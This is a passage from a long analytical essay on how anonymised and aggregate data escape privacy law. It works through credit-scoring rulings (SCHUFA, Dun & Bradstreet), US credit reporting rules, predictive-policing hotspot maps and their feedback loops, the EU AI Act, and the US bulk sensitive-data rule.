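The result also depends on choices the applicant never sees. Suppose that 100 of the 200 borrowers had been in the same job for at least two years, and that 10 of them defaulted, compared with 30 of the other 100. An applicant with three years in the same job now belongs to a group with a 10% default rate and gets the loan. This happens only if the person who built the model thought to split the group by time in the job.

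The group of 200 borrowers is also small, so a rate of 20% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The true rate for such people could plausibly be anywhere from 14.5% to 25.5%, a range that includes the bank's break-even point.

### Who owes what to whom

If a bank keeps its original loan records and can match them to the anonymised file, the file is still personal data for the bank, so the exemption does little for it. The exemption matters more if the bank deletes the originals, or if it passes the anonymised file to a software firm that builds the model and sells it back. The table follows the second of these arrangements.

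| Stage | Who acts | Duties under the GDPR | Owed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting loan records | Bank | All of them | Past borrowers |
| Anonymising the records | Bank | A legal ground, notice, and a record of the method and tests | Past borrowers |
| Choosing groups and fitting the model | Software firm | None, if the file and the model are anonymous | Nobody |
| Scoring the applicant | Bank | A legal ground, fairness, accuracy and access | The applicant |
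| Refusing automatically | Bank | Also an Article 22 exception, safeguards and an explanation | The applicant |

The bank can anonymise the records without much difficulty. The EDPB presumes that the legal ground for the original processing also covers anonymisation if the anonymisation is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes. The firm then makes its most important choices, such as whether to consider how long someone has held their job, when neither the past borrowers nor the applicant has any rights over the data. A later section covers the EU AI Act's separate rules for credit scoring.

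### When a score counts as a decision

Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies instead of calculating their own. For a long time, an agency could answer complaints by saying that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this defence in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, calling these trade secrets. The data protection commissioner in Hesse declined to intervene, and OQ went to court.

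The CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) describes scoring in terms that fit the example of the 200 borrowers. An agency assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has. The court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

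The court ruled this way mainly to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it. Under the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position may produce scores only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. If it relies on a national law, that law must require safeguards, including sound statistical methods and measures against discriminatory effects.

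The ruling leaves the same gap open one step earlier, when a firm sells the bank a formula and never sees an applicant's details. SCHUFA had calculated a probability about OQ from her personal data, whereas such a firm has not produced a score about anyone. The bank then owes the explanation, but it is the firm that knows how many past borrowers were in each group and which alternatives it rejected. The court's reasoning about the missing explanation applies just as well here, but Article 22 is limited to decisions about an individual, so it probably does not cover the firm.

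German law went slightly further by setting conditions on the data behind a score. When the court ruled, a federal statute allowed businesses to use a score for decisions about contracts only if those data were demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method and included more than addresses. A lender can hardly demonstrate relevance without evidence about past borrowers, so such a rule gives it a reason to demand that evidence from its supplier. The German court doubted that the statute was compatible with the GDPR, partly because it regulated the use of scores but not their production.

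### What a refused applicant can learn

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation of an automated credit assessment must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also contradicted the assessment by showing her credit standing as very good.

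A Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information CK would need. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers received the same value. The expert said the agency should also give CK a list of the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The court asked, among other things, whether she was entitled to know where the model's parameters came from.

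The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, but it did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand either. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

Such an explanation would be useful to the loan applicant. The bank might say that it used the applicant's housing status and existing car loan, and that someone without the car loan would have been accepted. The applicant could correct a mistake, such as a car loan they had already paid off, and ask a member of staff to reconsider.

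But this explanation does not cover how the model was built. The applicant would not learn that the 20% came from only 200 people, how old their loans were, what the firm counted as a default, or that time in the job would have separated good risks from bad. One argument for requesting these details is that the court wrote that the "logic involved" can include the use of "personal data and other data", which might cover the figures behind the score. However, the court's conclusion concerns what the company did with the person's own data, and it gave no specific answer about where parameters come from.

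Companies cannot refuse disclosure simply by citing trade secrets or other customers' privacy. They must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. If the loan file really is anonymous, it reveals nothing about other customers, so the privacy objection no longer applies. Trade secrecy can still be raised as an objection, and the bank may not have the file.

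The right to an explanation is also weaker if a person takes part in the decision. The GDPR guarantees information about the logic "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22, which applies only to fully automated ones. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a loan officer who always follows the score should not count as human involvement, because the bank still draws strongly on the score. It is less clear whether an officer who sometimes disagrees with the score counts, and applicants can't easily find out how often that happens.

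### Aggregate credit data in the United States

The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates companies that assemble information about people and sell it for decisions on credit, insurance or employment. They may sell a "consumer report" only for purposes the act permits. A business that turns someone down because of a report must notify them, and they can dispute errors in the report. This lets applicants challenge entries in their own credit files, but not a group's default rate, because that rate isn't in anyone's file.

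It is less clear whether de-identified credit data count as a consumer report. Federal Trade Commission staff wrote in 2011 guidance that information can be a consumer report without naming a person if it could "otherwise reasonably be linked to the consumer". Credit bureaus and their customers have often taken this to mean they may freely sell data without names. One product averaged the credit data of the 5 to 15 households that share a nine-digit postal code.

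In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed stricter rules and offered three versions for comment (Federal Register, 2024). The CFPB cited research on re-identification, including the attack on the Netflix data.

| Version | De-identified data would be a consumer report if | Would it cover untraceable loan histories sold to build a model? |
|---|---|---|
| One | The same data with names would be one | Yes |
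| Two | Anyone could link them to a person | No |
| Three | They were reasonably linkable, informed a business decision about a particular person, or a recipient identified someone | No |

The business-decision condition in version three came closest to regulating group inference. If a company used the average income in a ZIP code to decide whether to send a particular resident an offer, that average would count as a consumer report, even if nobody could trace it to an individual. The CFPB worried that companies would use such data to exclude people from good offers or single them out for bad ones.

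It made an exception for building models, on the grounds that model development does not involve a decision about a particular person. The law would therefore have regulated an average that a company used directly to choose whom to write to, but not 200 loan histories used to build a formula that refused people credit. The exception had a purpose, since lenders use such data to avoid losses and offer competitive prices. Version one had no such exception, and the CFPB acknowledged that it would restrict or end the supply of data for research and risk scores. It would also have cut off the National Mortgage Database, which federal agencies use to monitor the mortgage market.

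None of the versions became law. In May 2025, the CFPB, under an acting director, withdrew the whole proposal (*Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)*, 2025). It said the proposal did not match its current interpretation of the act, which it was revising, and that commenters had questioned its authority to issue many of the rules. Any later attempt would have to begin with a new proposal.

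### Rights against inferences

In 2019 the Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". They called inferences "economy class" personal data, because people have weaker rights to see, correct, delete or object to them than they have over data they supplied themselves. They read the CJEU's earlier case law to mean that data protection law mostly governs what goes into an analysis, and that people must look to other laws for protection against its results.

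The proposed right would apply to inferences that are risky for the person and hard to verify, such as predictions used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the inference as unreasonable.

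The bank could easily show that default risk is relevant to a loan. It would find it harder to explain why renting a home should count against someone, and hardest to show that the score is reliable, because it would have to disclose that the margin of error includes its break-even point. A bank that had bought the model would need this evidence from the software firm before it could use the score. The proposal could therefore open the modelling stage to scrutiny without treating the old loan records as personal data.

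Mühlhoff (2023), in *Predictive privacy*, considers this too weak. On his account, someone violates a person's predictive privacy by predicting personal information about them without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment, even if the prediction is correct. He uses the term "prediction gap" for the step from a statistic about a group, such as a default rate of one in five, to treating one member as a likely defaulter. That step is a bet on a single case, and a more accurate model does not make the bet legitimate.

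Mühlhoff distinguishes prediction from re-identification and from intrusion (the theft of confidential data), neither of which prediction requires. If a few million Facebook users state their sexual orientation, the company can train a model on their records, with names removed, and estimate the orientation of everyone who chose not to say. Each user who consents to this use of their data is partly deciding for others. The company can then apply the model to millions of people at almost no extra cost.

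He therefore wants the law to protect society against the "prediction power" of large data processors, and to intervene when they build a model instead of waiting until they use it on somebody. Affected groups, and the community as a whole, could collectively exercise rights such as access and deletion. He notes that a company can currently satisfy an erasure request by anonymising the record, then keep training models on it.

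This describes the loan example well, because the important choices are made before there is anyone who could complain. But the definition is hard to apply to lending. Someone who asks for a loan expects the bank to estimate whether they will repay, so the prediction is arguably neither secret nor unwanted. And if accuracy is no defence, the theory gives a bank little help in choosing between two scoring methods. It is more persuasive when applied to the Facebook users, who had asked for nothing that required a prediction.

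### Learning from groups and discrimination law

The obvious objection to both proposals is that statistics are meant to tell us about people who were not in the data. A doctor who warns a smoker about cancer is relying on other people's records. The EDPB also accepts that researchers often anonymise data so that they can learn about people without knowing who they are. Lenders did not treat applicants as individuals before they had models either, and Mühlhoff himself mentions bank advisers who judged creditworthiness by stereotypes.

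Ignoring group differences also has a cost, which depends on how large the differences are. Suppose the bank has 800 other applicants with a 5% default rate. Lending only to them earns it €56,000. Lending to all 1,000 earns €4,000 less, but gives loans to the 160 people in the riskier group who would repay. If half of that group defaulted, lending to everyone would cost the bank €40,000, and it would probably raise its prices for everyone or lend less. This is a good argument against banning group predictions, but it does not justify letting the bank keep the group's size and error rate secret.

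Defenders of the current rules can add that discrimination law already covers the worst harm. For example, European law prohibits lenders from treating people worse because of their ethnic origin. It also prohibits neutral-looking rules that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the lender can justify them. Both prohibitions apply whether or not the underlying data were anonymous.

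However, they do not cover every unfair score. Renters with car loans are not a protected group, so a model that scores them wrongly because it was built on too few records may not discriminate in the legal sense. CK complained that the agency's explanation contradicted its own assessment, and such a contradiction would have been just as serious if it had happened equally often to everybody.

Indirect discrimination is also difficult to prove from outside the bank. Suppose the rule about renters excludes 30% of applicants from one ethnic minority and 10% of everyone else. Each rejected applicant sees only their own refusal. Showing the disparity would require comparing the two groups' refusal rates, but the anonymised loan file may not record ethnicity, which the bank might have removed to make the borrowers harder to identify.

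## Police crime maps built on area statistics

A police crime map gives scores to places rather than people. Police can use it to decide to patrol a street every evening, even if it contains no records of anyone who lives there. Residents therefore have no score of their own to request, whereas a loan applicant can ask the bank for theirs.

### From incident reports to patrols

Police build crime maps from past incident reports, which give the type, time and place of each offence. A program divides the area into squares or hexagons, counts the incidents in each, and ranks these cells by how many future incidents it predicts. Commanders then send patrols to the highest-ranked cells. PredPol, an American product that many police departments used in the 2010s, gave extra weight to recent incidents because burglars often return to the same neighbourhood within days.

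Suppose each burglary adds 0.10 to the number expected in its cell the next day, and this addition halves every week. Cell A averages 0.05 burglaries a day and has had one today and one a week ago, so its score is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.20. Cell B has a higher average, 0.15, but no recent burglaries, so it ranks below A. The output lists only cells and their scores, not victims or suspects.

*Protecting Lives, Building Hope* (2026), the UK government's knife crime plan, describes a national map that divides England and Wales into nearly 1.5 million hexagons of 0.1 square kilometres, each about the size of ten football pitches. All the knife crime that police recorded in the year to March 2025 happened in under 2.5% of them. That share is less striking than it sounds, because the roughly 53,000 offences could have filled only 3.6% of the hexagons even if no two had happened in the same one.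 Individual hexagons in central Birmingham had 18 or 19 offences each, which is better evidence of concentration.

The analyst's choices also affect which streets rank highest. Davies, Birks and Smith tested different settings on violent and sexual offences in West Yorkshire in *What are we measuring?*. Smaller cells and shorter periods of past data captured more crime in fewer places, but the list of places changed more from month to month. A street may therefore gain or lose patrols because the analyst chose six months of data instead of 24.

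In *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations*, the UK government promises more patrols, new CCTV, live facial recognition and knife arches (walk-through metal detectors) in the chosen hexagons. It also encourages forces to use stop and search in hotspots, while acknowledging that Black people are 3.8 times as likely as white people to be searched.

### The EU's ban on predicting offenders

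Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act prohibits the sale or use of an AI system that predicts whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. These characteristics include nationality, place of residence, level of debt and type of car. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts.

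Place-based prediction falls outside the ban, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), because in principle it does not assess a specific individual. One example is a system that scores parts of a city for burglary or knife crime to help the police decide where to patrol. But if a program then uses an area's score to profile someone who lives there, the Commission considers the system person-based, and the ban can apply.

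It takes the same approach to group profiles. The police may build a description of typical offenders from other people's past crimes, but applying it to a particular person counts as profiling that person. The AI Act can therefore cover a group inference, but only once a system has applied it to an individual. The table applies these rules to one hexagon's score.

| Use of the score | Does the ban apply? |
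|---|---|
| The police send more patrols to the hexagon | No |
| An officer searches someone there, partly because it is a hotspot | Probably not, because no AI system has assessed the person |
| A program predicts which residents will offend from their address, age and nationality | Yes |
| A program adds the score to its assessment of a suspect, to support a detective who already has evidence | No, but the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply |

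A developer cannot avoid the ban by adding a token factor to the third system, because the Commission requires any other factor to be "real, substantial and meaningful". The second use is harder to regulate because the officer uses no software to get from a fact about the place to suspicion of a person. The US Supreme Court held in *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000) that being in a high-crime area is not enough to justify a stop, but that officers may take it into account.

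The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and regulators have said little about the ban so far. About a year after it took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that nobody had announced any enforcement of the Act's prohibitions.

The Act does not govern British policing, which already distinguishes less clearly between analysing places and analysing people. When the UK government launched the mapping programme in August 2025, it said the AI behind the map would examine how to combine previous incident locations with criminal records and the "behavioural patterns of known offenders". The knife crime plan also describes panels of local professionals who use hotspots to decide which children to look at, with the aim of helping those who have been suspects in several crimes. The panels discussed more than 1,300 children in their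 first three full months and referred over half of them to support such as mentoring.

### How patrols change the records

Crime maps use recorded crime, which depends partly on where police officers spend their time. Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, and residents of each report 100 offences a month. The police have 1,000 hours of patrol to divide between the districts, and for every 20 hours, officers find one offence that nobody would have reported, such as drug possession.

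In the first month, North happens to get 600 hours and South gets 400. Officers find 30 offences in North and 20 in South, so the recorded totals are 130 and 120. The table shows what happens next under four ways of dividing the hours.

| Rule for dividing patrol hours | Month 2 (North / South) | Month 3 (North / South) |
|---|---|---|
| All to the district with more recorded crime | 1,000 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 |
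| In proportion to all recorded crime | 520 / 480 | 504 / 496 |
| In proportion to the offences officers found | 600 / 400 | 600 / 400 |
| In proportion to the offences residents reported | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 |

Under the first rule, police record 150 offences in North and 100 in South in the second month, so the decision to patrol North looks correct. Patrols may also deter crime, but not necessarily enough to stop the feedback loop. If they reduced residents' reports in North by 16%, police would still record 134 offences there. Under the second rule, the gap nearly disappears because residents' reports greatly outnumber the offences officers find. Under the third, the chance result of the first month becomes permanent.

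In a 2018 mathematical analysis of this kind of feedback, Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed that a program learning only from what officers find can end up sending nearly every patrol to one district, even if that district's true crime rate is only slightly higher than elsewhere. Including residents' reports weakened the effect but did not remove it.

The best-known test with real records is Kristian Lum and William Isaac's 2016 simulation of Oakland, California. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug offences recorded by the city's police, and used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived. The estimated users were spread across the city, but the algorithm mostly targeted a few areas with mainly non-white and low-income residents. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the survey suggested both used drugs at similar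 rates. When the researchers added 20% to recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent patrols, it predicted even more crime in the same places.

No officers acted on these predictions. PredPol said its product did not predict drug offences because officers' choices affect where they find such offences. The simulation is therefore good evidence about what happens if a force uses data that depends on those choices, but not about every crime map. Victims report many robberies and stabbings, so officers' choices should have less effect on a map of knife crime.

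In 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had made for 38 American jurisdictions, and found that areas with more Black, Latino and poor residents generally received more of them. This does not show whether the predictions were wrong, since reported crime may also have been higher in those areas. In 2023 The Markup compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with police crime reports, and fewer than 100 matched. That success rate, below 0.5%, is hard to interpret alone because each prediction covered a small square for part of a day. Such a square could have ten times the usual risk and still have no crime on most days, so a fairer test would compare it with squares the program did not choose. PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

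Amnesty International UK reported in *Automated Racism* (2025) that almost three-quarters of police forces in Britain had used prediction tools. At least 33 forces had done so, 32 of them to predict crime by place, according to Prolific North's *Amnesty accuses Greater Manchester Police of “supercharging racism” with tech*. Amnesty wants the tools banned because it believes they learn from discriminatory records and send officers back to the same communities. Its count is good evidence of how widespread the tools are, but it is harder to tell how much of the racial disparity in British policing they cause, because officers also stop and search people without them.

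### The case for sending patrols to hotspots

Police forces can reasonably reply to these criticisms that they have to patrol somewhere, and that a map directs them to where people are being robbed and hurt without singling out any resident as a likely criminal. Spreading patrols evenly would leave the worst-affected streets with less protection, and the victims there often belong to the minority groups that critics worry about.

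There is also good evidence that hotspot patrols can reduce crime. The N8 Policing Research Partnership's *Hotspot Policing* (2026) reports a presentation by Julia Wire of the College of Policing, who said that reviews of many studies found an average reduction of about 16%. The studies found little sign that crime moved elsewhere, and nearby areas often benefited too.

Results from the British national programme are weaker. The Home Office's *Hot spot policing in England and Wales, year ending March 2023* (2025) compares violence and robbery in the same hotspots on days with and without patrols. Offences fell by 7% on patrol days in the programme's first year, but the main analysis for the second year, which combined results from 18 forces, found no significant effect. The Home Office thinks patrols probably became less effective or forces ran them less consistently. Alternatively, repeated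 patrols may have started to deter crime on the other days too, which this comparison would miss.

The evaluation also supports part of the critics' argument. The Home Office left out offences "intrinsically linked to the presence of officers", because more patrols would otherwise have appeared to cause more crime. In a separate analysis of weapons and drugs possession, it found that the police cleared up 20% more cases on patrol days. If a force includes such offences in its next map, the map will partly show where its officers patrolled.

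PredPol's developers ran a randomised trial in Los Angeles and reported in 2015 that patrols guided by their algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols guided by human analysts' maps had no significant effect. A follow-up in 2018 found that the racial mix of the people arrested was about the same under both methods. That is reassuring about replacing an analyst with an algorithm, but both methods used the same police records, so any bias in those records could have affected both.

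The College of Policing's *Knife crime prediction model* states that a model used by West Midlands Police is on average 38% more accurate than a traditional hotspot approach. But if a force measures accuracy against the offences it records, a map can score well partly because officers patrolled the areas it highlighted. Before adopting the model, the force took its planned use to an ethics committee, whose review led to no changes in the modelling.

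Even a successful map has a limited effect nationally. Davies and colleagues estimated that if the police and their partners tackled the causes of crime in the 420 highest-priority hexagons and reduced knife crime there by 35%, national knife crime would fall by only about 2.5%. This implies that these hexagons account for about 7% of it. The government's target for its pilots is a 30% local reduction, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026), while its national goal is to halve knife crime within a decade.

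In November the Home Office's *‘No Place for Knives’ campaign launches in London hotspots* (2026) reported that knife crime had fallen by 11% since the 2024 general election, and knife-enabled robbery by 18%. These figures do not compare mapped hotspots with similar places that got no extra money, so they cannot show how much the map contributed. Robbery had already fallen by 10% when the government published its plan in April, just as the main hotspot fund was starting.

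### Whether a small area can have privacy

Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot edited *Group Privacy* (2017), a collection of essays about analysis that targets groups instead of individuals. Software may create such a group, and its members may not know that it exists or that they belong to it. Floridi compares most people to sardines, because fishermen try to catch the shoal rather than any particular fish. He argues that a group can therefore have its own right to privacy, and that protecting each member separately is not enough.

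A group right to privacy seems to fit a hotspot, where residents and visitors share the extra searches and cameras but no individual has a record to correct. However, it is hard to decide who would exercise that right. A shopkeeper who has been robbed may want more patrols, while a teenager who has been searched may want fewer. Many of the people searched may only be passing through. An elected council could speak for the residents, but that would be ordinary local politics more than a privacy right.

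Existing law might offer another route. Under the EDPB's test, a hotspot score easily relates to people through its effect on them, because the police use it to decide where to search people and scan their faces. Whether those people are also identifiable depends on how many of them there are. (Police forces follow separate data protection laws in both the EU and the UK, but these define personal data in much the same way.)

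Hexagons in England and Wales have about 42 residents on average, but the number varies widely. If a hexagon contains a single farmhouse and the map shows three violent incidents there, the score is probably personal data about the family, because it relates to them and anyone with an ordinary map can work out who they are. In a city district with 10,000 people per square kilometre, a hexagon has about 1,000 residents, and its score singles out nobody, however much it affects the people there. For example, removing one victim's record from a Birmingham hexagon with 19 knife offences leaves 18, and the police would still patrol it.

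Treating very small areas as personal data would therefore mainly protect isolated households, while most hotspots for street crime are in busy town centres. Making the cells smaller would bring more of them within the law, but it would also make the map more intrusive. Sampson recalls in *Crime mapping in the AI era* that when West Yorkshire's police published Britain's first street-level crime map about 20 years ago, the UK's data protection regulator urged other forces to be very cautious about such detail. He argues that publishing detailed maps helps residents hold the police to account.

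When a police force turns named incident reports into counts, the duties that apply protect the victims and suspects in the reports but not the people who later encounter patrols planned from those counts.

Residents can check some of the analysis themselves. The police publish individual incidents every month with street-level locations, according to *About data.police.uk*, and Davies and colleagues used open data for their West Yorkshire tests. To detect a loop like the one between North and South, residents would also need to know how many hours officers spent in each place and which offences were discovered by officers. Forces had to give the Home Office their patrol data as a condition of hotspot funding, but a resident would have to request it under freedom of information law, and the force could refuse if it thought disclosure would help criminals avoid its patrols.

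## Laws that keep anonymised data in scope

The anonymised loan file and most of the crime map fall outside data protection law because nobody can trace them to people. A few laws still apply to anonymised data. The US government wrote the strictest of them to keep Americans' data away from foreign governments, not to protect privacy.

### The American rule on bulk data

A Department of Justice rule that took effect in April 2025 limits who may receive large collections of Americans' sensitive data. Covington's *Department of Justice Issues Final Rule* (2025) stresses that the rule is a national security regulation and that many of its definitions differ from those in privacy law. The department's *Data Security* page compares it to export controls.

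*Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids Americans to sell or license bulk data to six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The ban also covers companies based in those countries or at least half owned by their governments or by firms based there, and foreigners who live there or work for such companies. Americans who hire any of these parties as suppliers or staff, or accept their investment, must follow security requirements from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. All of these deals are banned if they give the recipient access to genomic or similar biological data.

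The rule applies once one American party has given one foreign party access to enough data within 12 months.

| Kind of data | Applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Large-scale data on a person's proteins, RNA or gene regulation | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
| Locations accurate to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
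| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

If a file combines several kinds of data, the lowest threshold applies. There is no minimum for location data from listed government sites or for sensitive data that a seller markets as being about government staff.

The rule's restrictions apply "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted". For example, an American lender that removes the identities from 12,000 borrowers' loan histories can sell the file freely to a software firm in Ohio, or to a firm in Dublin if the contract forbids resale to the six countries. It cannot sell the file to a firm in Shanghai, though it could probably hire that firm to build a model under the security requirements.

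It is less clear whether the rule covers aggregated data. The rule excludes data that do not relate to an individual, so a table of average hospital bills by state is probably out of scope. But the government also lists aggregation among the safeguards for restricted deals, which suggests that aggregated data can still be in scope. Privacy + Security Academy's *Myth Busters* (2025) warns companies that neither anonymising nor aggregating data is an easy way to avoid the rule.

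The rule's example for trained models is a chatbot that can reproduce the American health records in its training data. If the developer licenses the chatbot to its Chinese parent company, and knows or should know that the parent could extract those records, the licence counts as a prohibited sale of the records. A model that reveals no records may fall outside the rule, even if it has learned a lot about Americans in general.

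### Why the government refused an exemption

Several commenters asked for data that meet a recognised standard, such as HIPAA's Expert Determination, to be exempt. They argued that such data are hard to link to anyone and that medical research depends on them. One added that the government's studies did not prove that truly anonymised data can be re-identified.

In *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the Department of Justice said that weakly anonymised data carry similar risks to the original data, and that the countries of concern are trying to exploit them. It declined to define "anonymized" because techniques change and it wanted to cover "any claimed method for or attempt at" anonymising. This makes enforcement much easier, because a company cannot avoid the law by claiming that its data are anonymous. In Europe, a regulator may have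 to inspect a company's database to establish that the law applies.

The department's evidence includes location data that journalists bought from a broker. One set contained 3.6 billion points tied to advertising IDs on people's phones, and the journalists used it to work out the homes, workplaces and names of national security officials. *WIRED* bought similar data and tracked as many as 189 devices inside a German air base that reportedly stores American nuclear weapons.

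These cases show that pseudonymised histories are dangerous, which few people now dispute, but they are much weaker evidence that well-anonymised data is. A better argument for the rule is that nobody outside an intelligence service knows what other files it holds. In a test by the US health department, a team with commercial data could identify almost nobody in Safe Harbor records, but that result is a poor guide to what a government with stolen medical or personnel files could do.

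The department also worried about group inference. It argued that a small sample can reveal facts about a much larger population, and cited research suggesting that location data could be used to estimate troop numbers. European data protection law would largely not apply to such an estimate, because it need not identify any soldier.

The thresholds are not well suited to that second worry. A random sample of 10,000 patients is within the limit for health data and would show how common a condition is among Americans to within about one percentage point. The thresholds do more to limit how many individuals a foreign government can look up, but imperfectly, because each pair of parties has its own allowance. In the department's example, 50 organisations could each give the same Chinese company genomic data on 99 people, or nearly 5,000 in total. The department used this example to argue against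 higher thresholds, and admitted that it had no reliable basis for setting them more finely than by factors of ten.

### Exemptions and checks

The rule does not apply to deals that are a normal part of financial services, telecommunications or a multinational's internal administration, such as payroll. Federally funded research and clinical trials regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are also exempt. Drug companies may send patient data to a foreign regulator to get a medicine approved, but only if the data are de-identified or pseudonymised. In this one area, therefore, anonymisation still leads to an exemption, along with a duty to keep records.

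The rule also doesn't cover unpaid research. An American scientist may share bulk genomic data with a co-author in China if no money or other valuable consideration is exchanged. But the transfer is illegal if a Chinese university pays for the study and receives the same data in return, even though the risk to the people in the data seems much the same.

Since October 2025, companies that make restricted deals have had to keep records of their data flows and pay for an independent audit every year. The company must keep the auditor's report for ten years and provide it if the government demands it, but need not publish it or otherwise submit it. Only American firms that are at least a quarter owned by covered foreign parties, and whose restricted deals involve cloud computing, must file annual reports. Any company that rejects an offer to take part in a prohibited sale must report the offer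 within 14 days.

The maximum civil penalty is $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Deliberate violations can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. The government gave companies that were trying to comply a grace period until 8 July 2025, according to Orrick (2025). The Department of Justice's programme page lists guidance but no penalties or prosecutions. The latest dated item there is a September 2025 update to its FAQ. Mondaq's *DOJ Posts New FAQ for the Bulk Data Rule* reports that the department added an answer about how to report somebody else's violation. The absence of listed penalties or prosecutions is weak evidence about how seriously the government takes the rule, because investigations could be under way in secret.

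None of these checks concern how an analysis affects people. Neither the borrowers in the lender's file nor applicants rejected by the resulting model get notice or a right of access. An auditor would examine who could access the data, but would have no reason to ask whether the model was accurate.

### Promises, offences and limits on transfers

Other laws leave anonymised data mostly free but attach a few duties to them.

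| Law | Whom it binds | What triggers the duties | Does it cover aggregates? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bulk data rule | Americans dealing with certain foreign recipients | Giving access to data above a threshold | Unclear, but probably not if the figures describe no individual | Independent auditors, for restricted deals; the government on demand |
| California's privacy law | Businesses that hold de-identified data, and their recipients by contract | Treating data as de-identified | No | State authorities, usually after a complaint |
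| UK Data Protection Act 2018, section 171 | Anyone | Re-identifying data without permission | Probably not | The regulator or prosecutors, after the event |
| Japan's privacy law | Businesses that make or hold "anonymously processed information" | Making it, passing it on or trying to identify someone | No | The regulator can demand reports and inspect |
| EU Data Governance Act | Public bodies and those who reuse their protected data | Reusing the data, or sending some of them abroad | Yes, if they count as highly sensitive | The public body can verify methods and results |
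| EU Health Data Space Regulation | Organisations that obtain health data through it | Using the data, or sending some of them abroad | Yes | Health data access bodies, which can impose fines |

California's conditions follow a test the Federal Trade Commission proposed in 2012. A business must take reasonable measures to stop anyone linking the data to a person or household. It must also promise publicly not to re-identify the data, except to test its own methods, and must bind every recipient by contract to the same conditions. Virginia, Colorado and many other states have similar rules, and Virginia also requires companies that disclose de-identified data to exercise reasonable oversight of the recipients. California separately prohibits most re-identification of patient records that were de-identified under HIPAA, and contracts to sell those records must repeat the prohibition. This fills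 part of the gap that HIPAA leaves for Safe Harbor files.

Aggregate information is exempt without having to meet these conditions, so a retailer that sells only customer statistics in California doesn't have to promise anything, no matter how detailed its tables are.

In Britain, it is an offence for anyone, including a stranger who finds a file online, to knowingly or recklessly re-identify data without the consent of the organisation that removed the identities. A person who reasonably believed that the individual concerned had agreed, or would have agreed, has a defence. The offence applies to personal data that can no longer be attributed to someone "without more", which mainly describes pseudonymised data. A bank that uses truly anonymous loan histories to reject an applicant commits no offence, because it has not re-identified anybody.

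Japan created the category of "anonymously processed information" in a 2015 reform, after a public outcry over a railway company that sold passengers' travel records to the technology firm Hitachi. The company had removed the names but had not told the passengers. A business that makes such information must now follow the regulator's standards, protect the details of its method, and publish the kinds of information the data contain. Before sharing the data, it must also announce how it will share them and tell the recipient that they are anonymously processed. Neither party may try to identify anyone in the data. The public notices would help outsiders trace a data pipeline, since they reveal that a dataset exists, but they do not name the people in it, and ordinary statistics need no notice.

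The European laws are unusual in regulating some data that pass the GDPR's test for anonymity. The Data Governance Act, which has applied since 2023, lets the EU set special conditions for sending "highly sensitive" non-personal data from public bodies to countries outside the EU. The Health Data Space Regulation uses this power for health data, which can count as highly sensitive if someone might re-identify people by means beyond those reasonably likely to be used, for example because the data describe only a few patients or because technology is expected to improve.

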